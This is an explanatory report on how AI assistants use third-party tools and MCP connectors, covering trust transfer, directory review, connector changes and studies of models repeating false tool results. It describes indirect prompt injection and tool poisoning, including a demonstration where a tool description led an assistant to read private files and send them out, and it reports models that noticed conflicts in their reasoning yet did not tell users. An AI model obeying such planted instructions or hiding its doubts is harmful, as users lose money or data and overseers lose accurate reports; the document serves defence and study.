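# Trust and accountability when AI assistants answer from third-party tools

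## How an assistant answers from someone else's tool

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a product built on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Besides answering from what the model learned in training, an assistant can call tools. A tool is a service outside the model, such as a web search, a booking system, a database, a program that runs code, or another AI system. Often a different company runs it. The tool returns data or text, called the tool result, and the assistant works this into a reply in its own words.

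Models need tools because their training stops at some date and covers only what was in the data. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, lists current prices, today's weather and the contents of a database as things a model needs a tool to fetch. So the facts that go out of date fastest, often the ones a user is about to act on, tend to come from outside the model. The user still reads one reply in one voice. How much trust that reply deserves, and who has to cover the loss when it is wrong, depend partly on companies the user may never have heard of.

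The dependence grew in stages. In the 2010s, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa let outside companies add functions, which users mostly called by name. ChatGPT gained plug-ins in 2023, which let the model pick the outside service itself. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the programmer Willison (2025), lists a security flaw in these plug-ins from May 2023. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data (Granados 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The Model Context Protocol project likens it to a USB-C port. A tool provider builds to the standard once, and any assistant that supports it can connect. A connector is a packaged link between an assistant and one outside service. Since December 2025 MCP has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. By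 July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). These downloads show how many products now build on MCP, though not how many people use it.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks a travel agency's assistant for the cheapest refundable room for three nights. The agency has connected the assistant to a booking tool that another company runs. The tool lists Hotel A at €140 a night (€420 for the stay) and Hotel B at €125 a night (€375). The hotels are invented, but the steps follow Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer documentation.

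Before the traveller types anything, the agency's software has handed the model a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description in plain words and a schema, which is a form stating what information the tool needs. In OpenAI's system these entries go into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the head of a conversation, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*. Under MCP the tool provider's own server supplies the entries, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to change over time. An outside company's words can therefore sit in the text the model reads before the user has asked for anything. Then the sequence runs like this:

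1. The software sends the traveller's request to the model, together with the standing instructions and the tool list.
2. The model picks a tool. Nobody has to write a rule tying hotel questions to the booking tool, because the model goes by the descriptions and the conversation.
3. The model writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and some arguments: the city, the dates, refundable rooms only. It can do no more than that. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. Software belonging to the agency or to the assistant's maker carries out the call.
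4. The booking tool returns its list, and the software adds the list to the conversation. In Anthropic's interface, when the agency's software has run the call, the result travels inside a user message, the same type of message that carries the traveller's own words.
5. The model processes the whole conversation again, now with the list in it, and either writes the answer or asks for another call.

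Some tools run without passing through the agency's software. Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, where the model may search and read results several times before the agency receives a response, which includes a record of the searches and their results. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the software show users what it is about to send. Because these are only recommendations, a deployer that wants quick answers can leave out both steps.

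The model receives the tool's schema and result, but not its code. It also doesn't learn how the booking company ranks hotels or where it gets their refund terms, unless the provider includes that information. The traveller knows even less. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), which addresses models that invent or misreport results, gives the example of an assistant that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to take on trust that the assistant called the email service, that the service returned three results, and that "about the deadline" describes them fairly. The traveller has to trust the hotel answer in the same ways, and also has to trust the booking tool's list itself, since an assistant can faithfully report a bad list.

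### Instructions and data in one stream

By step 5, the agency's instructions, the traveller's question and the hotels' descriptions have become one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. Markers show where each message begins and what type it is, and makers train their models to follow them. But the markers are tokens too. Willison writes that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens," and a model cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it.

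Engineers have solved this problem in earlier systems. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it with the old telephone network, where control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem: attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command, so the database treats anything in the data slot as data.

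David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no slot reserved for data. He says a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, so training or labelling can only add one on top. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever completely close this gap, and he advises designers to limit the damage instead. The origin of a piece of text matters so much here because, once the model reads it, nothing in the model guarantees that it will be treated only as information.

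The assistant also reads results from different tools in the same stream of text. If the agency connects an email tool alongside the booking tool, a sentence in a hotel description can influence what the assistant does with email. For this reason, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) treat risk as a property of the whole session rather than of any single server.

### Who can see and change what

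Five parties contribute to the hotel answer, though one company can fill several of the roles. For example, Anthropic makes Claude and also runs its web search tool.

| Party | In the example | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The traveller | The request, the answer, and whatever the product shows of the tool's work | The request; sometimes whether a call goes ahead |
| Assistant's maker | The company that develops the assistant | What passes through its own systems | The model's training, and how the assistant chooses tools and treats results |
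| Deployer | The travel agency | Its own instructions, the conversations in its product, and the results that reach its software | Which tools the assistant can call, the standing instructions, the display |
| Tool provider | The booking company | The arguments of each call | The tool's description, the ranking, and what the results contain |
| Author of the content | Hotel A's staff | Usually nothing until a booking arrives | The hotel's description, prices and refund terms |

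The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds some of these boundaries into its design. It calls the application that runs the assistant the host, and the tool provider's end of the connection a server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should neither read all of it nor see into other servers. This limits what the booking company learns about the traveller, but the company still receives anything the model includes in the call's arguments, such as the fact that the traveller is recovering from surgery.

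People who judge a tool by the company behind it easily miss the last row of the table. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), a paper on defending AI agents, sorts the tools that fetch information by who can write what they fetch. In an email program, the function that reads the user's drafts returns the user's own words, while the function that reads incoming mail returns whatever strangers have sent. The same firm may run both with equal care. The booking company is also respectable, but it passes on descriptions written by thousands of hotels.

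### Trust transfer

The traveller chose the agency, and perhaps the assistant, but not the booking company. Trust transfer means extending trust in one party to another linked with it. Here, the user's trust in the assistant extends to a tool the user never assessed.

Research on early online shops applied the idea to the web. *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites* (Stewart, 1999) proposed that an unknown company could gain some initial trust through its ties to something people already trusted. *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) tested this proposal by experiment. A link from one site to another led people to think that the two companies did business together and resembled each other, which raised their trust in the linked site. Trust here meant believing that a company was competent, benevolent, honest and predictable.

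In a related experiment, *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, Stewart and Zhang (2002) had people shop for a laptop using a computing magazine's site, which they tended to trust, and the site of a vendor they did not know. In a pretest with 114 usable responses, any link between the sites led people to perceive more dealings between the companies. People who perceived more dealings tended to trust the vendor more (a standardised effect of 0.21), and those who trusted it more tended to have a stronger intention to buy (0.29). Perceived similarity had no effect. People also perceived a closer relationship when the link was labelled as a partner's rather than an advertiser's, though later work found no difference between the labels.

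These effects are modest, come from people looking at web pages more than twenty years ago, and apply to assistants only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because Stewart's shoppers could see both companies, whereas a traveller who reads that Hotel A costs €140 and is refundable may not know that a booking company was involved. A traveller who doesn't know this forms no opinion of the company and extends their trust in the assistant to the tool. Naming the tool in the answer would at least give the traveller something to check. But if Stewart's findings do hold for assistants, naming it could also lead the traveller to trust the booking company more than it has earned, because the assistant appears to vouch for it.

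### Belief and authority

An assistant can give a tool result belief or authority. It gives belief when it accepts the result as fact and uses it in the answer or in deciding what to do next. It gives authority when it follows the result as an instruction. For example, a refund term can affect the answer if the assistant only believes it, but a sentence in a hotel description that tells the assistant which hotel to recommend works only if the assistant follows it.

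The agency connected the booking tool so that the assistant would believe its results most of the time, and an assistant that rejected every price would be useless. But neither the agency nor the traveller meant the assistant to follow instructions from a hotel's marketing staff. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between instructions. Instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, among others, and each has a level of authority. Tool messages have no authority of their own. OpenAI also trains its models on tasks in which instructions with different levels of authority conflict. OpenAI reports that this makes the models more robust against instructions planted in tool results, but some still get through.

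Ranking instructions by priority does not stop an assistant from believing false information that a tool returns. A false refund term, for example, contains no instruction for the assistant to refuse, so researchers test separately whether an assistant repeats falsehoods and whether it obeys instructions in the tool's output.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction in *SoK*, a survey of research on the security of AI agents. They divide an agent's run into belief (its picture of the world, built from the text it has taken in), intention (the plan it forms) and permission (what the surrounding system lets it do). A tool result updates the agent's beliefs, which shape its next plan. Permission in their sense covers access, such as whether the assistant can charge a credit card. It is separate from authority, which is about whether words in a result can steer the plan. For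 example, a hotel's text can determine what an assistant recommends even if the assistant has no permission to book anything.

### Three ways for the hotel answer to go wrong

A tool can give a wrong answer without anyone intending it. Suppose neither room is refundable, but the booking tool marks Hotel A as refundable. The assistant rules out Hotel B and recommends A for €420, and the traveller later has to cancel and loses the money. The call itself succeeded, so the MCP field for reporting failed calls correctly shows no failure. The agency's software can also check results against a declared format, which would catch a number in a refund field that should hold a yes or no, but not an incorrect yes. The hotel may have changed its terms without telling anyone, or the booking company may have been slow to update its records, and the result would look the same in both cases.

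To illustrate manipulation, suppose both rooms are refundable, so the right answer is Hotel B at €375. Hotel A's description contains text addressed to the assistant rather than to guests, and because of it the assistant recommends A and the traveller pays €45 too much. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text in content the assistant will read so that the assistant treats it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides such text in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. Hotel A only has to edit its own listing, and needs no access to the assistant or to the agency's or booking company's computers. Defences built to stop harmful actions may not help, because a bad recommendation involves no action. Sequeira and Iqbal's system blocks tool calls the user did not authorise, but they explicitly exclude cases where injected text changes only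 the answer. A hotel can also lie in its description without instructing the assistant, in which case it is trying to be believed, as advertisers do.

Commercial bias is a slant in a tool's results, or in the assistant's choice of tool, that puts someone's revenue ahead of the user's request. Both rooms are refundable again, but this time the whole result is true. The booking company lists Hotel A first because A pays it commission, and the assistant recommends the top entry, so the traveller again pays €45 too much. With only two hotels and both prices visible, a model may well compare them and choose B anyway. The slant does more harm when two hundred hotels match and the tool returns only the first ten, without B. The assistant can then report the list accurately, and anyone who checks the answer against the tool result will find nothing wrong.

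## Choosing which tools to connect and checking them again later

The travel agency can pick its booking tool from a directory of connectors that an assistant's maker publishes, or it can connect any server whose address it knows. Anthropic labels unlisted connectors "Custom" and does not review them. It also lets a company list a version of its connector with safe defaults and give business customers a separate, unlisted address for a version with wider permissions. If the booking company gives the agency such an address, the directory label applies to a version the agency isn't using.

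### What a directory listing proves

To list a server in Anthropic's directory, a developer connects it to a portal, which reads in the server's tools and flags any that lack a title or a risk mark. Software then scans the submission for compliance with Anthropic's policy, and by default the connector is labeled "Community". Developers cannot apply for the higher label, "Verified". Under its review criteria, Anthropic may promote listings it has flagged as highly useful, and reviewers then test each tool.

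The agency can take a Verified checkmark to mean that the tools worked and met the policy when Anthropic tested them. "It isn't a security audit," Anthropic writes, and the developer can change the tools at any time, whatever the label. An earlier wording of Anthropic's *Connectors directory* said that the company reviewed Verified connectors for security as well as reliability and compatibility, so a deployer that relied on the checkmark then may have trusted it too much. The label also does little to limit what a connector can access, because once a user connects a Community connector, its tools get the same access as any other connector's.

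Anthropic takes the developer's word for part of a listing. It asks developers to declare whether they own the service behind the connector and whether the connector handles health data or sponsored content, and to confirm that they have run every tool. It does not ask them to prove that they own the web domain.

OpenAI's listings are for plugins, which it used to call apps. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to verify their identity, as individuals or businesses, before they publish. Developers also supply test prompts with expected responses. OpenAI stores a copy of each tool's definition and may run automated scans or manual reviews, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. Common reasons for rejection include failed test cases, risk labels that don't match the tool's behaviour, and results containing personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention.

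The two makers differ most in what happens after listing. OpenAI periodically fetches the tool definitions and compares them with the published ones. If the booking company adds a tool for cancelling reservations, that tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If the company rewrites the description of its search tool, the old description stays in use until the new one passes. Anthropic promises "initial and ongoing reviews" in its directory policy, but the policy sets no schedule for them and doesn't mention holding back changes until they pass a check.

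Neither process prevents changes to the software behind the definition. OpenAI keeps the definition, "not a copy of your server implementation", and developers can change live results without a new review. The booking company could start ranking hotels by commission, and comparing the definitions would not reveal the change.

| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone on a paid Claude plan (on team and enterprise plans, an owner) | Individuals and businesses that have verified their identity |
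| Check before listing | Automatic scan; a person reviews some submissions | Automated scans or manual review; the developer's test cases must pass |
| What users see | A checkmark or the label "Community" | A listing, with prominent placement only for plugins OpenAI selects |
| Risk marks | A title and whichever mark applies, read-only or destructive | Read-only, destructive and open-world, each set to true or false |
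| New or rewritten tools | The developer can change them at any time | They wait for automated checks |
| New server address | Existing connections keep the old address | A new host needs a new plugin and a new review |
| New code or results behind the same definition | Live at once | Live at once |
| Advertisements | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Both makers also forbid descriptions that interfere with the model's use of other companies' tools.

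### What a tool declares about itself

Besides its name, description and schema, an MCP tool can have annotations. Four of them indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does. Model Context Protocol maintainers chose cautious defaults, so an application should assume that a tool without annotations can make changes, including destructive ones. OpenAI adds that an action can be destructive even if it can be undone, and it includes cancellation among its examples of destructive effects. The booking company would therefore have to mark its cancellation tool as destructive.

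Applications can use these marks to decide whether to ask the user before running a tool. Depending on the settings, Claude can run a tool marked read-only without asking and ask before it runs one marked destructive. If a destructive tool is wrongly marked read-only, Claude could therefore run it without asking, and the traveller could lose the reservation.

Nothing in MCP checks the declarations. The Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to treat the marks as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) principles apply the same caution to any description of a tool's behaviour. When the maintainers debated the marks, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked how an application could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Each application decides which servers to trust, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers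 wrote in March 2026 that most treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. That makes the rule almost circular, because the user may have relied on the same declarations when deciding to install the server.

Both directories require descriptions to match what a tool does, but many descriptions on public servers don't. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, most often because the description overstated what the code did. A language model judged each pair twice, once looking for agreement and once for conflict, and a further pass settled disagreements. A small fraction of servers accounted for most of the mismatches. The count includes vague descriptions and honest neglect, so not every mismatch is an attempt to deceive.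 In one of the paper's examples, a weather tool also stores the user's query and reports it to an analytics service, which its description doesn't mention. A deployer usually couldn't repeat this comparison for a remote connector, because the provider keeps the code.

The marks are also patchy. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on reachable servers in the official MCP registry, a public list of servers separate from the two makers' directories. Developers had marked 65.8% of the tools as either destructive or non-destructive, but this mark has no meaning on a tool that only reads. Only 12.9% of the tools had a mark that applied.

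Many applications ignore the destructive mark anyway. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source applications and developer kits and found that the mark changed nothing in 39. Seven of these asked the user before ordinary calls regardless of the mark, while 32 had no approval step by default. Those 32 included all 16 developer kits in the sample, which is especially relevant to an agency that builds its assistant on one. Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if applications asked the user about every tool not marked as safe. For the 25 applications, the share of pairings in which a destructive tool could run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining cases involve destructive tools marked as harmless. Users would also be asked about harmless tools in 82.6% of pairings, up from 32.5%.

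### Commands hidden in descriptions

*MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, brought wide attention to the problem of hostile tool descriptions. The model reads a tool's full description, but many applications show the user only a short summary, so whoever writes the description can give the model commands that the user never sees. Invariant Labs named this tool poisoning and classed it as a form of indirect prompt injection.

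The company demonstrated it on Cursor, a coding assistant. In the first experiment, a tool that appeared only to add numbers got the assistant to read private files and pass their contents to the tool's provider. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialogue did not show everything the call would send. In the second, the description of one tool changed how the assistant used a separate, legitimate email tool, so that messages went to the wrong person. The second result is the bigger problem for the travel agency because the assistant need not call the malicious tool at all, so a log of calls could show only tools that the agency trusts.

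Invariant Labs also described what security researchers call a rug pull, in which a provider offers a harmless description, waits for approval and then replaces it. Similar swaps had already occurred in software package indexes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists further variants, including a new server address and altered code behind an unchanged interface. In March 2026, it still described MCP applications as not alerting users when a tool's definition changed.

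Invariant Labs tested the method on servers it had built itself, which shows that it works but not how often anyone uses it. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched 14,353 servers from the official registry for hidden commands, found none, and calculated that the rate is below 0.027%. That limit is too low, because the scanner looked for known patterns and would miss disguised commands. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories in the scan, and applying the same formula to those repositories alone gives a limit of about 0.09%. Open, crude poisoning does seem to be rare in the registry, but a scan of one day's code cannot rule out that someone will later replace a safe tool definition with a harmful one.

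### How often connectors change after approval

PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of connectors, tracked 2,517 Claude and ChatGPT connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 for its report *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*. It found that 931 of them, or 37%, changed at least one of their tools, descriptions, inputs, permissions, addresses or instructions to the model. In July the Russian site SecurityLab covered the report in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* ("Do you think you know what permissions you gave your AI agent?") (Antipov, 2026). The headline said that a third of the connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks, but the figure counts connectors with any of these changes, as the article itself correctly reports.

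Changes to permissions were much rarer than new tools (1,686) or rewritten descriptions (1,127). Connectors requested 86 new permission scopes, the individual items of access that a user grants. PromptArmor reports that Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox went from none to 8. If the total includes all three, they account for 57 of the 86. Twenty-one connectors that could only read gained tools that write, which is under 1% of the sample, and 12 existing tools went from read-only to write-capable. Another 283 connectors began giving the model standing instructions through a field that ChatGPT had just introduced, so part of the 37% reflects one new feature.

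The 37% may still be too low for connectors that were there from the start. PromptArmor counted 1,442 connectors across the two directories in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so many of the 2,517 must have been added after the start, which gave PromptArmor less time to see them change. A rare change can also matter a great deal to the deployer it affects. Dropbox's connector kept the same name while its tools that could write increased from 3 to 10 and its destructive tools from 0 to 4.

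Servers also change in the official registry, where anyone can publish one. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their registry description, their software packages or their address. In 40.6% of them, at least one change left every identifier the same. Most of this is mild, since rewritten descriptions alone affected 36.4% of the servers. The 370 servers that moved to a different host deserve more attention, although Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations. Users can't tell a migration from a takeover, because the registry records both the same way. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions.

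Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reports much lower figures. Over 30 days, 11.9% of registry entries changed in any field and 3.3% changed their description. The two studies differ mostly in what they count. Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with only one published version, which cannot have changed by that measure. The servers that Kraishan counted as changed make up 21% of all 21,643 in the registry. This is close to the 19.1% that Bharti measured over 89 days, though Kraishan's records cover up to eleven months.

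### Choices for the deployer

The agency first has to decide how many tools to connect. A larger set covers more requests, and a second booking company lets the assistant compare prices. But each tool adds text that the model reads and a definition that somebody has to recheck. Willison, commenting on tool poisoning, warned against mixing tools that act on a user's behalf with exposure to untrusted input. A short list is the better default. PromptArmor notes that Claude's settings also allow control over individual tools within a connector, so the agency could keep hotel search and switch off cancellation.

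A first-party tool, which the agency or the assistant's maker runs, has fewer unknowns. The agency knows about changes to its own server before they happen, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers accept that a company can base its rules on marks from its own internal servers. But the agency may need a third party for what it lacks, in this case rooms in thousands of hotels. It then does better to connect to the company that runs the service than to an intermediary. OpenAI refuses plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. Even a direct connection can involve other companies. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service, so the agency should ask the booking company whether its connector does.

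Popularity is little help in choosing among third parties. Anthropic ranks its directory by usage, but Kraishan found almost no correlation between the number of security findings a scanner reported for registry servers and their stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Popular servers did somewhat better once Kraishan adjusted for the size and age of their code. Only 56% of the findings Kraishan checked by hand were correct, and the scanner's errors could hide a real relationship.

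Whether the agency can freeze a tool at one version depends on where the tool runs. If the agency installs the software on its own machines, it can keep one version until it has tested the next. Invariant Labs recommends this, along with checking a hash, a short code computed from a text, which changes whenever the text does. With a remote connector, the agency can freeze only the definition, as OpenAI does, and the provider can still change the code. A frozen version misses repairs, however, and a frozen definition can outlive the tool it describes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which followed MCP servers through successive releases, found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped 22.1%. Automatic updates avoid the resulting breakages, but they also allow a rug pull, in which a tool is changed maliciously after it has been approved. For a remote booking tool,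 a reasonable compromise is to accept changes that only remove a tool and hold anything new or rewritten until someone has read it.

A single review takes little effort and may be enough for software that the agency keeps at a fixed version on its own machines. For anything remote, the figures above support repeated review, but what should trigger it is an open question. PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to predict future ones. Bharti's data gives this some support, since the most active 5% of servers made 61% of all changes, but the method works badly for descriptions. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose description changed next, and none of the new ones. Bharti recommends a new check whenever the hash of a description changes, plus a regular sweep of the whole catalogue. Bharti studied the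 registry's short blurbs, not the tool descriptions that the model reads, but a deployer with a dozen connectors can apply the same routine to every connector's full definitions and doesn't need to rank them.

### Signs that a tool has changed

MCP has its own notice for a changed tool list. The Model Context Protocol specification says only that servers which offer it "should" send it, and since the version of July 2026 the application must also subscribe, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. A hostile provider has every reason to stay silent. The agency is safer keeping a dated copy of everything it approved and watching for these signs itself:

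- The name, description, schema or marks of a tool differ from the stored copy.
- A connector that could only read now has a tool that writes, or it asks for new permissions.
- The server starts giving the model standing instructions, or rewrites the ones it had.
- The server's address moves to a different host. In Claude, a connector whose listing has a new address appears under "Custom", and the directory shows it as not installed.
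- Calls that used to work begin to fail. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.
- The same test question gets a different kind of answer.

The last sign matters because it can appear without any of the others. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same recorded calls to tools on 16 MCP servers. From 22 days onward, seven tools gave different answers, although every server still reported its original version number. Different answers are not always suspicious. One of the seven tools reported current conditions, which should change, and hotel prices also change daily. The agency would do better to test with questions that have stable answers, such as the refund terms of a room it has booked itself, and to check with the hotel if the answer changes.

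## Testing whether the assistant repeats false results

If the booking tool wrongly marks a room as refundable and the agency's checks miss the error, the traveller depends on the assistant to question it. In 2026 several research groups tested whether assistants do this by altering the tool's results for questions with known answers and checking what the assistant told the user. The broadest test, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 models and three tools: web search, a second AI model that writes summaries, and a program that runs code.

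Researchers had already studied a simpler version of the question, in which they picked a passage and put it in the model's prompt. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues studied what models answer when the passage contradicts what they learned in training. Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model may accept such a passage when it is coherent. ClashEval, a test from the same year, measured how often models give up a correct answer when the passage is wrong, and how this depends on the size of the error and the model's confidence. An assistant with tools writes its own queries and can search again if something looks off, so it has more chances to catch an error than the models in these studies.

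In an early test with tools, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) planted a mistaken call in the middle of a task and let the model carry on. Most models soon recovered from a wrong choice of tool, but after a wrong value in the call, such as a wrong date in a hotel search, they tended to "blindly trust the erroneous response". Completion rates fell by 2.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 23.3 points for the weakest model. When the value is wrong, the tool gives a true answer to the wrong question, whereas in the 2026 tests the answer itself is false.

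### Adoption rate and override rate

Yang and colleagues measure the adoption rate, which is the share of cases in which false content from a tool result appears in the final answer. They also measure the override rate, which is the same share calculated only over questions the model answers correctly without the tool. In the main tests, they asked the model each question three times without the tool and treated the answer as known if the model got it right at least twice.

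In a hypothetical test, an assistant gets 100 questions, each with a false search result. It repeats the false answer on 68 of them, an adoption rate of 68%. Without the search tool, it knows the answers to 55 of the 100 questions. It still gives the false answer on 31 of those 55, so the override rate is 31/55, or 56.4%. It also repeats the false answer on 37 of the 45 questions it doesn't know, a rate of 82%. In this example, knowing the answer makes the assistant only somewhat less likely to repeat a false one.

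Adoption alone does not prove a fault. The model has no independent source for tonight's room price, so it can do little but repeat what the tool returns. The override rate is better evidence because it covers cases where the model had other information to check the result against.

When web search returned plausible errors, Yang and colleagues found similar override rates for facts that change quickly (56.1%) and facts that never change (53.9%). An override can be reasonable for a fact that changes, such as who governs Germany, because a model might sensibly assume that a fresh search result is newer than its memory. But if the models had been reasoning this way, they would have given up fast-changing facts much more readily than permanent ones. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after reading altered search results.

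### How the researchers altered the results

For web search, Yang and colleagues asked models 418 factual questions. The models wrote their own queries and received up to five results for each. Another model had rewritten these results so that a false answer fitted smoothly into the text. The plausible false answers were real values that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. A cruder version inserted the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor. Another version used invented names and absurd numbers.

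The second AI model, or sub-agent, summarised documents that the assistant could not see. The researchers chose 45 papers and novels, and either replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one or added a false one to the true claims. One altered summary described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as relying on convolution instead of attention. An assistant could have spotted this error if it had learned about the original paper in training, but 15 papers came out after the models' training ended, so it could not have recognised false claims about those from training.

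The code runner handled 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor of up to 2 for smaller errors and between about 2 and 101 for larger ones. They also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

A simple rule graded the arithmetic, and a language model judged the other answers. In a check of 200 search answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98.5%. In all three of its mistakes, it missed that the assistant had adopted the false result. Summaries were harder to grade, so the sub-agent figures are less certain than the arithmetic and search figures. The three annotators each chose a different label for 29 of 155 summaries, and the judge agreed with the majority on 94.4% of the rest.

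### How much false content reached the answer

These are the averages over the 14 models:

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption, plausible errors | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override, plausible errors | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Adoption, other alterations | 12.6% (unrelated answer); 36.9% (invented name or absurd number) | 27.3% (added claim) | 24.5% (larger error) |

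No model resisted false results well with all three tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41.1% of plausible search errors, the lowest rate, and GPT-5.4 nano adopted 83.4%, the highest. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the false code results but 67.7% of the false search results, so a deployer can't assume that an assistant tested with one tool will behave the same way with another.

Models adopted the code runner's altered number 35.5% of the time on average, but the rate was 56.3% when the number kept its sign and only 14.7% when the sign was reversed. The average therefore understates the risk from wrong results that look right. The GPT models in this test solved between 85.2% and 93.6% of the problems on their own, but gave up about half or more of their correct answers when the code runner returned a wrong number.

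Most of the 14 models are small or mid-sized, so Yang and colleagues also ran 90 of the search questions on four frontier models to see whether the strongest models do better. Adoption was 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. These results are better than the average of the 14, though Gemini 3.7 Flash did better still. We can't rank the four models on these numbers, because the samples are small and the researchers asked each question only once without the tool. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, has a 95% interval from 13.6% to 54.5%.

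The pattern also held in longer tasks. Three models had an average override rate of 47.3% on questions that take several searches to answer, and seven models averaged 21.4% on arithmetic word problems. The rate was 91.9% when a sub-agent read a long text and the assistant answered a four-choice question from the sub-agent's report. That last figure probably overstates the problem. The models got only 40.3% of these questions right without the report, and guessing would give 25%, so some of the answers they "knew" must have been lucky guesses.

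Errors also combine. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching value in a table and use it in a calculation. With correct results from both tools, they got 98.4% to 98.8% right. When the lookup and the calculation were both wrong, accuracy fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and 19.8% with web search. The travel agency's assistant does something similar when it takes a nightly rate from one tool and converts the currency with another.

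### Doubts that the user never sees

In the search and code tests, Yang and colleagues found that only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning that it was doubtful. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which gave one in 53.3% of the search answers where it adopted false content. Without Muse Glimmer, the overall rate is 1.5%.

A model that doesn't warn the user may still have noticed the conflict. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that users often don't see. In the code tests, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in this reasoning in 87.9% and 96.0% of the runs where they then adopted the false number, and mentioned the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. One never warned the user in these runs, and the other did in 6.9% of them. Nearly all 14 models also called the code runner more often when its results were wrong, which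 suggests that they were checking.

It is harder to tell whether other models' reasoning contains the same doubts, because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries, which may leave them out. The two GPT models' summaries mentioned a conflict in 4.1% to 14.6% of runs where they adopted the false result. The researchers also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts, so some of the Qwen figures reflect minor issues.

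A model can also express doubt in its reasoning and still act on a false result. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, found that one small model used more hedging words early in the runs that later failed, but followed the misleading evidence anyway. Logs of the model's reasoning may therefore help the agency, where it can get them, to find bad tool results that aren't apparent from the answers, but the traveller doesn't have those logs.

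### Remedies and their costs

A remedy has to lower adoption without making the assistant doubt correct results. Yang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with correct results alongside adoption with false ones. They began with three instructions that a deployer could add to the assistant's standing instructions. "Compare" tells the model to set the result against what it already knows. "Verify" tells it to make a different follow-up query when a result conflicts with what it knows. "Disclose" tells it to report inconsistent evidence and explain which claim it used. These are the averages over six models:

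| | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
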